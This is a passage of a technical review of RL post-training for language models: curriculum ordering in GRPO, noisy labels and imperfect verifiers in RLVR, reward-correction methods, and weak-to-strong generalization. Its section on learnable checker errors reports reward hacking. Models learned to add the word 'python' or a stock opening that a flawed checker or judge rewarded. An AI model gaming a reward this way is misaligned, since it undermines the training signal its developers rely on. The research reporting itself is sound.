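There is a reason to order prompts from easy to hard in GRPO that didn't apply to the image experiments. A classifier gets a training signal from every example it misclassifies, however hard, but GRPO gets none from a prompt when every answer fails. Starting with easier prompts could therefore save a lot of computation.

Controlled experiments in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) fit this reasoning. Easier prompts produced larger gains early in GRPO training, and harder prompts helped more once progress had leveled off. The right time to move to harder prompts depends on the model, so several methods adjust the difficulty during training. AdaRFT raises or lowers a target difficulty based on recent rewards, DUMP favors datasets that produce large advantages, and SEC learns which problems to select. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) picks a difficulty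 level before the model writes its answers, whereas DAPO filters after the answers are written.

Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, tested an adaptive curriculum on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The puzzles have four difficulty levels, from two numbers to five. If the levels are numbered 0 to 3, training centers on level

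x = 3 × (share of training completed)^β

β controls how quickly the center x moves up the levels and is unrelated to the β in DPO. At β = 0.5, x is halfway up the levels after a quarter of the run. The sampler draws mostly from levels near x, but every level always has some chance of being drawn.

Every 100 steps, the method tests the model on 100 separate puzzles per level. It lowers β to move on faster if the model is ahead of schedule, and raises β if the model is behind. If accuracy on the two easiest levels falls below its earlier best, the method widens the range of levels so that the model practices those two levels again.

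Pant and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with four random seeds. Each method generated the same number of training answers.

| Countdown accuracy (%), by seed | 42 | 43 | 44 | 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a curriculum | 43.2 | 47.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 26.4 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard curriculum | 44.5 | 41.9 | 19.2 | 34.3 | 35.0 |
| Adaptive curriculum | 45.8 | 58.9 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 42.4 |

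Plain GRPO nearly failed on two of the four seeds, and both curricula did much better on those. On the other two, the fixed curriculum averaged 43.2%, slightly below plain GRPO's 45.1%, so its whole advantage in the overall average came from avoiding failed runs. This is valuable if such failures are common, but four seeds are too few to tell whether they are.

The adaptive curriculum beat the fixed one on every seed, but more than half of its average lead came from seed 43. On that seed, preventing the method from widening the range cut accuracy from 58.9% to 26.2%, which suggests that the results are very sensitive to small changes. The adaptive method changed both when and how often the model saw each level. On seed 43, it gave the hardest level a larger share of training than the fixed curriculum did. A shuffled run with the same overall mix of levels would separate the effect of the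 order from the effect of the mix, much as the random-order runs did for images.

### Five schedules on arithmetic and logic

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, ran a broader test. They used three kinds of computer-generated problems in which the structure of the solution sets the difficulty:

- arithmetic stories that require a chain of steps, with 1 to 5 steps in training and 6 to 18 in the test
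- arithmetic stories that require adding up several quantities, with 2 to 10 in training and 11 to 19 in the test
- puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, with 3 to 6 characters in training and 7 to 10 in the test

Curricula should work well for multi-step problems, because the harder problems contain easier ones. A model that can solve a four-step chain needs only one more step to solve a five-step chain.

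They compared random order with four curricula. Two went through the difficulty levels one at a time, either from easy to hard or from hard to easy. The other two started at the easy or hard end and kept training on earlier levels as they added new ones. The tests covered six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, using both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Every schedule had the same number of updates.

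No curriculum was consistently better than random order. The table shows accuracy on the hardest test problems for some of the GRPO runs, using the curriculum that moves up one level at a time.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more steps, Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| 11 or more steps, Llama-3.2-3B | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| 11 or more steps, Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 |
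| 11 or more steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 69 | 75 | 76 |
| 16 or more quantities, Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| 16 or more quantities, Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 87 | 85 |
| 16 or more quantities, Qwen3-0.6B | 51 | 59 | 58 |

GRPO often improved accuracy a lot, but training order changed accuracy by no more than two points. Answer lengths were also similar under every schedule. Runs with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, gave similar results.

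Mordig and colleagues cite the image experiments and a 2018 machine translation study as earlier evidence that no curriculum reliably beats random order. They found the same in post-training, as the older research would suggest.

It is less clear what their results imply for short training. In the GRPO runs on multi-step arithmetic, the model trained on each problem only two or three times on average. That is as few epochs as in the image runs where curricula helped, but those networks started from random weights, whereas language models have already learned a lot of arithmetic. With random order, Llama-3.2-3B reached at least 98% on every difficulty level it trained on, so the run was long enough for the task. A "short" run is probably best defined by how much the model still has to learn when training stops.

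A curriculum might also reach the same accuracy sooner. Mordig and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they fixed the number of steps and did not study speed. Pretraining is a more natural place to look for a speedup, because the model starts from random weights and sees most of the text only a few times. *Beyond Random Sampling*, a 2025 pretraining study by Yang Zhang and colleagues, reported faster progress with a curriculum in the early and middle stages of training. This finding fits the older result on short training better than the post-training experiments do.

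The difference from Countdown is harder to explain, since both studies trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO. On Countdown, the model could solve almost nothing beyond the easiest level after 100 steps. On multi-step arithmetic, it already solved at least 75% of the training problems at every level, so it had plenty to learn from in random order. But low initial accuracy isn't enough to make a curriculum useful. Llama-3.2-1B started at 4% on sums of ten quantities and still reached 94% with random order, perhaps because it learned the method from easier problems in the same batches.

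### Ordering and filtering

Many curricula change how much each example influences the model as well as when the model sees it, so they act partly as filters. This can happen even when the model sees every example equally often. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the first third of a run receives 56% of the total learning rate and the last third receives 11%, so sorting from easy to hard gives hard examples much less weight.

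DPO experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from filtering out hard pairs rather than from ordering pairs by difficulty. Easy pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted. When the researchers sorted all the pairs from easy to hard, performance rose at first, then fell when training reached the hard pairs. To test whether the model was forgetting the easy pairs, they mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch, but performance still fell.

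Filtering out hard pairs can hurt performance, a problem that a full curriculum might avoid. Mistral-7B scored 14.5% on GSM8K math problems after DPO on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, compared with 30.4% after DPO on all the pairs. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of math examples, which were often among the hard pairs, and partly to answers in the wrong format.

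### Testing the prediction about noisy labels

The computer-generated problems had correct answers, so Mordig and colleagues could not test whether curricula help when labels are wrong. A direct test for preference training would flip 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels and compare five ways of using the same data:

- all pairs, shuffled
- all pairs, from easy to hard
- a growing training set in random order
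- only the easiest pairs, shuffled
- only the easiest pairs, from easy to hard

Models that had not trained on a pair would score its difficulty, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Every method would have to use the same reference model and learning-rate schedule. If order itself protects against noise, the second method's lead over the first should grow as the share of flipped labels rises. If the protection comes from filtering, the last two methods should do equally well and beat the others.

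The reward-model experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who developed collaborative reward modeling, covers the first two of these methods. Sorting the pairs from easy to hard, without dropping any, raised accuracy by about seven points at every noise level. The order seems to have helped, but no more with noisier labels than with cleaner ones. Even the comparison without added flips may have involved noisy labels, because of errors already in the dialogue data. The experiment also had no control in which the training set grew in random order, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from putting easy pairs first.

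## Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiers

In RLVR, a checker compares the model's answer with a reference answer or runs its code against tests. The reference can be wrong, the checker can reject a correct answer over its format, and incomplete tests can pass faulty code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. One audit it cites found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Researchers disagree about how much damage these errors do, and there was a similar dispute earlier about image classifiers.

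### Massive label noise in image classifiers

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues argued that ordinary networks can learn from extremely noisy data without any special method. They added randomly labeled examples to a correctly labeled training set. With 100 random labels per correct label, a network still classified more than 90% of MNIST test digits correctly. With ten per correct label, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 85%.

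Even with 100 random labels for every clean one, the correct label is still the most common. With ten classes, about a tenth of the random labels are right by chance, so 101 labels include about 11 correct ones and 10 for each wrong class. A network with enough data can learn from this small difference. The results were similar when the errors favored particular classes, until the most common wrong label became nearly as frequent as the correct one.

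The number of clean examples also mattered. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took about 2,000 clean examples with ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 with fifty. Most earlier studies had corrupted part of a fixed dataset, so more noise also meant fewer clean examples. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects and found that losing clean examples did more harm than adding noisy ones. Random labels mostly cancel within a batch, which leaves a weak signal from the clean ones.

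*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with unlimited data, certain networks need no protection against uniform noise at rates below (K − 1)/K for K classes, the same limit as for symmetric losses. For label noise in general, the paper conjectures that methods that use the noisy data will do better than methods that ignore it. The older work therefore supports the conclusion that networks tolerate a great deal of noise if the correct label remains the most common one and there are enough clean examples.

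### Spurious rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards improved its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards improved it by 29.1 points. Training on wrong reference answers also produced large gains. But according to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

A random reward is equally likely for every answer, so on average it favors none, and the gain must come from something else. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. Under random rewards, clipping can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen already tends to reason in code-like steps, which helps with math. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how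 varied the model's answers are.

Other researchers suspect that the gains come from memorized test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to shortcuts inside the network that retrieve memorized answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes the difference between model families to pretraining, because further pretraining on math made Llama respond to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does.

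None of these explanations implies that RLVR is robust to noise. If a model gains 21 points from rewards that contain no information, a similar gain after training on wrong labels is no evidence that it learned anything from those labels. A useful experiment has to compare wrong labels with correct ones and with a reward that ignores the answer.

### Checking the wrong labels

Zhu and Kang (2026) ran that comparison in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They first checked whether the supposedly wrong labels were actually wrong. Shao and colleagues had built their noisy dataset from answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that didn't match the reference. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these labels and found eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the reference, and sometimes the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent expression.

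They then cleaned the whole dataset:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all valid answers to each problem.
2. A symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong label with that list.
3. GPT-5 judged whether the labels that still looked wrong were equivalent to a valid answer in some other form.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, added any errors to its instructions and repeated the process until a new sample of 100 contained none.

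This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. The cleaning may have missed some correct labels. If only 16.4% of the labels had been correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels about 1% of the time. Any correct labels that remain would make wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned set of wrong labels. The model scored lower than one trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another high-school contest. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box worked as well as training on wrong labels or better, by 1.2 to 5.6 points. The model trained on wrong labels solved more problems than the untrained model on the first attempt, but fewer over several attempts.

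The wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, which made them easy to learn. During training, the model received 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, and its answers became less varied. This is the same confirmation bias as in small-loss selection.

Using random integers between 1 and 1,000 as labels did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained accuracy. A possible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which gives rare lucky matches a strong effect. If one answer in a group of 16 happens to match a random label, its advantage is about 3.9, whereas each of eight matching answers would get an advantage of 1.

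These results undermine the claim about wrong labels more than the one about random rewards. Random rewards don't depend on the answer, so mislabeled "wrong" answers cannot explain the 21-point gain. The harm from wrong labels also depends on the noise rate. Average accuracy fell by 9.8 points when all the labels were wrong but by only 1.5 points when 10% were, which makes "destructive" a strong word for the effect at low noise rates.

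Zhu and Kang tested the effect of real errors in Text2SQL, which means translating a question into a database query. They reviewed 600 training examples from the BIRD dataset, with one researcher proposing corrections and another checking them, and corrected 372 (62%). They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version and tested them on a separately corrected benchmark. Models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected version. Since both versions contained the same examples, the corrections are the likely cause of the difference. But 62% is an unusually high error rate, and the loss would presumably be smaller on a more carefully built dataset.

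Other experiments found much greater tolerance for a different kind of error. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 study by Lv and colleagues that reversed the reward of every answer to 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Reversing the rewards for a question lowers the probability of correct answers but rewards all wrong answers equally, whereas a wrong reference taken from the model's own errors rewards one particular mistake. Similarly, in the preference experiments, errors favoring shorter responses did far more harm than random flips.

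### Correcting the reward

If the checker's error rates are known, the corrections that Natarajan and Patrini developed for classifiers have direct counterparts for rewards. Let ρ₊ be the false-positive rate, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and ρ₋ the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a correct one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived a backward and a forward correction. The backward version replaces the observed reward r with

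(r − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

This corrected reward averages 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14.

The forward correction weights the answers so that the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect checker. It needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₋. Suppose the checker rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If an accepted answer gets weight ρ₋ = 0.2 and a rejected one gets −(1 − ρ₋) = −0.8, correct answers average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Wrong answers therefore become less likely, and the probability they lose goes to correct ones.

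Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejected answers is enough.

### Why GRPO cancels a constant correction

The backward correction subtracts a constant from the reward and divides by another constant. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes both changes. For example, when the checker accepts two of eight answers, the original rewards of 1 and 0 give each accepted answer an advantage of 1.73. The corrected rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 have a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.62, so the advantage is still 1.73.

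The forward weights cancel too, because they equal the reward minus 0.8. A pass-or-fail reward has only two values, so any correction that depends only on the reward and fixed error rates just shifts and rescales the reward. GRPO removes that shift and rescaling when it standardizes the rewards for each prompt's answers separately, so error rates that vary only from prompt to prompt don't help either. A correction can change the standardized rewards only if the error rates differ between answers to the same prompt.

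Gupta and Joshi point out that Cai and colleagues avoid the cancellation by applying their correction after the standardization. But adding the same amount to every answer's advantage doesn't change the average update. So if the error rates are constant and clipping plays no role, weighting accepted and rejected answers differently can change the size of a prompt's average update but not its direction. The direction is already right without the correction, as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

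Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from these corrections with real checkers. In a test where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. Format errors differ between answers to the same prompt, so the argument about constant rates doesn't apply to that result.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the cancellation in *Noise-corrected GRPO* and address it by changing the divisor. They apply the backward correction, subtract the mean and divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect checker's rewards would have. This restores the update to the size it would have with clean rewards.

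They also tested the backward correction with the ordinary divisor, which should give the same updates as no correction.

| GSM8K accuracy (%), Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO | No correction | Backward only | Backward and new divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial noise, ρ₊ = 0.2, ρ₋ = 0.1 | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| First reward model as checker | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| Second reward model as checker | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

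The first two columns differ by up to 3.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues read the drop in the second row as confirmation that the backward correction is not enough by itself. But by their own argument the correction should have changed nothing, so the difference probably reflects chance variation between runs or some detail of the code. The full method gains 2.2 to 2.8 points in all three comparisons, but these gains are smaller than that difference, and three comparisons with one small model are weak evidence.

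Most of their experiments used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The shift still cancels, but the rescaling remains, so the correction just multiplies the rewards by 1 / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

| GSM8K accuracy (%), by false-positive / false-negative rate (%) | 5 / 15 | 10 / 20 | 20 / 30 | 30 / 40 | 40 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor that multiplies the rewards | 1.25 | 1.43 | 2 | 3.33 | 10 |
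| Qwen3-0.6B, no correction (74.3 with clean rewards) | 71.1 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | 71.8 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, no correction (65.7 with clean rewards) | 60.1 | 59.8 | 53.0 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, corrected | 70.6 | 71.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 38.5 |

The correction helped in every column, and for Qwen it helped more as the noise increased. Larger rewards can help because they reduce the relative weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A developer could get the same effect without knowing any error rates by weakening the penalty and raising the learning rate.

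The results for Llama suggest that the original settings were too conservative. At the lowest noise level, multiplying the rewards by 1.25 raised accuracy by ten points, which put it five points above training with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. It seems more likely that multiplying the clean rewards by 1.25 would have raised accuracy too, which a single extra run could test.

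### Why forward correction failed on wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang tried Cai and colleagues' forward correction on data with 50% wrong labels and gave it the true noise rates. Neither it nor four other variants, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, did better than plain GRPO. All of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean labels. On the Text2SQL data, forward correction gave no consistent improvement and made one model clearly worse.

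They attribute the failure to the method's assumption that errors occur independently across answers. A wrong reference answer affects every attempt at its question. Suppose half the questions have wrong references. The checker rejects every correct answer to those questions and accepts answers that match the wrong reference, but it makes no mistakes on the other half. The false-negative rate averages 50%, although it is either 100% or 0% for each question.

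A constant correction can't fix this, because it changes only the size of each question's update, and the update for a question with a wrong reference answer still points toward that answer. Flipping-aware DPO handles the same problem in preference data by using a separate error rate for each pair. The equivalent for RLVR would be to identify which reference answers are wrong.

### When noise only slows learning

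Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether an unreliable checker changes where training ends up or only how long it takes. Their answer depends on one number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 1 − ρ₋ − ρ₊

A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6. For a single prompt that the model solves with probability p, they derived the speed of learning under GRPO as proportional to

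(J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. When J is above zero, p rises toward 100%. When J is zero, the model drifts without learning, and when J is negative, correct answers die out. Above zero, noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate.

Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory on natural errors, using unit tests that passed some faulty programs but passed correct programs more often than faulty ones. Since J was positive, the theory predicted that faulty programs that passed the tests would not become more common, and they didn't in any of three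 model families. The theory also predicts that these programs will gradually disappear, but this began to happen in only one family.

The slowdown can be large. If the checker never rejects correct answers, the theory predicts that the remaining error rate eventually falls as the inverse square of training time, so reducing it by a factor of 100 takes ten times as long. If the checker rejects any correct answers, the error rate eventually falls only in inverse proportion to training time, and the same reduction takes 100 times as long.

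*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested whether extra computation can make up for an inaccurate verifier. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were trained on GSM8K with false positives and false negatives added to the verifier's judgments. Sampling more answers per prompt did not close the accuracy gap with models trained without these errors, and the benefit of additional answers shrank quickly.

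This counts against the practical hope that computation can replace a good checker, but it doesn't directly test the theory. The theory predicts that the gap closes with longer training, whereas more answers per prompt make each update more precise.

The gap might also persist because of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which Rad and colleagues' basic result leaves out. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that with this penalty, noisy rewards lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. The size of the effect depends on the penalty's strength. For a prompt that the starting model solves half the time, with ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.2, their formula limits the final success rate to about 82% at a penalty strength of 1, but allows practically 100% at a strength of 0.1. At moderate noise, a weak penalty therefore can't explain a large gap.

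The two experiments also differ on which errors do more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that, at J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0% when false negatives dominated and 14.6% when false positives did, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. On GSM8K, false negatives did more harm. Rad and colleagues' formula suggests how both results could be correct. The table shows how fast a model learns with each of three checkers at J = 0.3, relative to a perfect checker.

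| Relative speed, by the model's success rate on the prompt | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 70% of wrong answers, rejects no correct ones | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Rejects 70% of correct answers, accepts no wrong ones | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Makes both errors 35% of the time | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

False positives slow learning more when the model usually fails, and false negatives slow it more when the model usually succeeds. The Python model solved about a fifth of its problems at best. The GSM8K models probably succeeded more often, since their problems are at grade-school level. Lenient tests are therefore the bigger concern for a developer training on very hard problems, and strict answer matching is the bigger concern for one improving an already capable model.

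### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A high J does not protect training if the model can find a kind of wrong answer that always passes. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects all wrong answers except those containing a certain phrase. At first, 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase, so J is 0.89. But wrong answers with the phrase pass more often than correct answers do, so training can favor them. If the model comes to use the phrase in every wrong answer, the false-positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to −0.1.

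Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues made a checker for arithmetic problems accept any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger like this worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model used it before training. In another study, the judge was a language model that tended to approve stock openings. As a result, 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

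In RLVR, the model writes the answers that the checker scores, so a scoring error that is rare at first can become common. The older research has no close equivalent. Label errors there could depend on the example, but a classifier cannot change which examples it trains on.

### Wrong labels that the model never reaches

Because the model writes its own answers, some wrong labels do no direct harm. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a noisy label (a wrong reference answer) active if the model sometimes produces it and inactive if it never does. With an inactive label, every answer in the group fails, so the model learns nothing from the question. In a classifier, by contrast, every wrong label affects the loss.

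An inactive label therefore has the same effect as removing one training example, which DAPO's dynamic sampling would do automatically, whereas an active label rewards a mistake. This also helps explain why the model's own errors are such harmful labels, because the model has already produced them.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 math problems. For inactive noise, they replaced reference answers with strings the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they used a wrong answer from the model's current attempts as the reference each time, so there was always a mistake to reward. Active noise is harsher than a fixed wrong reference, because the model may stop producing the fixed answer.

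They noticed that early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate even on questions with wrong labels. What it learned from clean questions carried over to the others. In their theory, correct answers win as long as the share of wrong labels stays below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

where G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the updates from clean and mislabeled questions, and γ measures how much learning carries over between questions. If the strengths are equal, the limit is 50% when γ = 1 and 20% when γ = 0.25. Rolnick and colleagues' networks needed the correct label to be the most common one for similar images. Here, clean questions have to outweigh mislabeled ones through what they have in common.

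Their method, online label refinement, uses this early progress to replace labels. For each question, it records the model's most common answer in every epoch and the share of attempts that gave it. After about five epochs, it replaces the reference with the current most common answer if two conditions hold:

- the share of attempts giving the most common answer has been rising
- the current most common answer is also the one that has come first most often so far

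The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

| Accuracy (%), by share of labels wrong | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive labels, GRPO | 44.5 | 38.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 36.2 |
| Inactive labels, with refinement | 44.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 | 38.9 | 37.4 |
| Active labels, GRPO | 38.2 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Active labels, with refinement | 44.0 | 38.7 | 41.9 | 37.2 | 25.1 |

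With 90% inactive labels, only 80 usable problems remained, yet the model still gained 11 points over its untrained accuracy. With 90% active labels, it ended below its untrained accuracy. At noise levels between 30% and 70%, accuracy under the two kinds of noise differed by less than two points, which is less than the theory would suggest. Refinement helped in every column, but its gains varied irregularly, from 1.7 points at 30% active noise to 6.4 at 50%, so the individual figures are probably uncertain by several points.

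Older methods for noisy labels mostly failed in the same setting. With 50% active noise, plain GRPO scored 35.5%, label smoothing 35.1%, and a penalty on overconfident predictions 36.6%. Small-loss selection scored 18.1%, well below the untrained model and below a random selection of the same data, which scored 34.8%. In a classifier, small-loss selection keeps examples that are probably labeled correctly. Yang and colleagues explain that a low loss in RLVR often means that all the answers in a group passed or all failed, so the filter keeps questions from which the model learns nothing.

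Relabeling transferred better than filtering. Online label refinement, like DivideMix, replaces suspect labels with the model's own predictions, and it has a similar weakness when those predictions are wrong. In Yang and colleagues' main run with active noise, more than 90% of the replacement labels were correct. But their theory assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, the method could keep a wrong label that matches it, or even replace a correct label with it. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so their dataset would be a harder test of the method.

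## Training strong models on labels from weaker ones

In RLVR, a model's own mistakes make harmful labels because the model learns them so easily. A related question is what happens when the mistakes come from a different, weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people must supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge. A small language model takes the place of the human supervisor:

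1. Fine-tune the small model, the teacher, on correct labels for half the data.
2. Have the teacher label the other half.
3. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, as a ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is 75% accurate, the student 85% and the ceiling 95%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only imitates its teacher has a PGR of zero.

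Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering science questions, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20% even for very weak teachers and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, PGR was usually about 10%, and this result is the most relevant because the task is the closest to RLHF. The largest student was GPT-4, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest.

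### Random errors and learnable errors

Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions with 75% accuracy and its errors are random. In a large group of similar questions whose correct answer is yes, it will label about three quarters "yes". A student that learns one answer for the whole group will learn "yes" and get every question in it right, even though about a quarter of its training labels are wrong.

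Now suppose the teacher mislabels every question with a double negative, and these make up a quarter of the data. A student that can recognize double negatives can match every label, including the wrong ones, which gives it the same 75% accuracy as the teacher.

A teacher can also make both kinds of error. If it mislabels the 10% of questions that contain double negatives and another 15% at random, its accuracy is 75%. The student can avoid the random errors and reach 90%, which gives a PGR of 60% when the ceiling is 100%.

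Burns and colleagues ran a similar experiment with linear classifiers on a language model's internal features. When the teacher used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce every error and barely improved on the teacher. When they instead made equally accurate labels by randomly flipping correct ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels. They then randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher that the student could copy. The student's accuracy ended up close to the teacher's accuracy before the flips, so the student had corrected for the flips but still copied the teacher's own errors.

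Errors by real language models fall somewhere in between. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single epoch, much as it does for networks that memorize wrong labels. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

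### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy on the language tasks rewards the student for trusting its own answers. If f is the student's predicted probability of "yes", f_w is the teacher's, and f̂ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1, the loss is

(1 − α) CE(f, f_w) + α CE(f, f̂)

where CE is the cross-entropy between a prediction and its target. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so this equals ordinary training on the mixed target

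(1 − α) f_w + α f̂

For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first 20% of training. The rounding cutoff adjusts so that half of each batch rounds to 1, matching the balanced classes in these datasets.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 70%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 30%. At α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so training makes the student more confident in its disagreement. If the cutoff is near one half, then once α exceeds 0.5, after about 13% of training, the target gives the student's current answer more than half the probability on every example. The teacher therefore has most of its influence early on, before the student has had much time to learn the teacher's errors.

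With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students, it worked slightly worse than ordinary training. In a replication with open models, the research group EleutherAI found that a version of this loss was the only method tried that showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

The mixed target is almost the same as one from research on noisy image labels. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, trained networks on the target

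βt + (1 − β)z

where t is the recorded label and z is the network's current best guess. This is the confidence loss with β = 1 − α, apart from the soft teacher labels and the moving cutoff. Reed and colleagues started from a network already trained on the noisy labels, which has a similar purpose to the gradual increase in α. On handwritten digits, β = 0.8 worked best, so the network's own guess had a weight of only 20%, compared with up to 75% for GPT-4. A pretrained model presumably deserves more trust. Bootstrapped targets also raised the average precision of a person detector from 30.9% to 44.6%, on images where many people had no label.

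Reed and colleagues also tried the network's unrounded probabilities, q, in place of z. The loss then splits into two parts:

β CE(q, t) + (1 − β) H(q)

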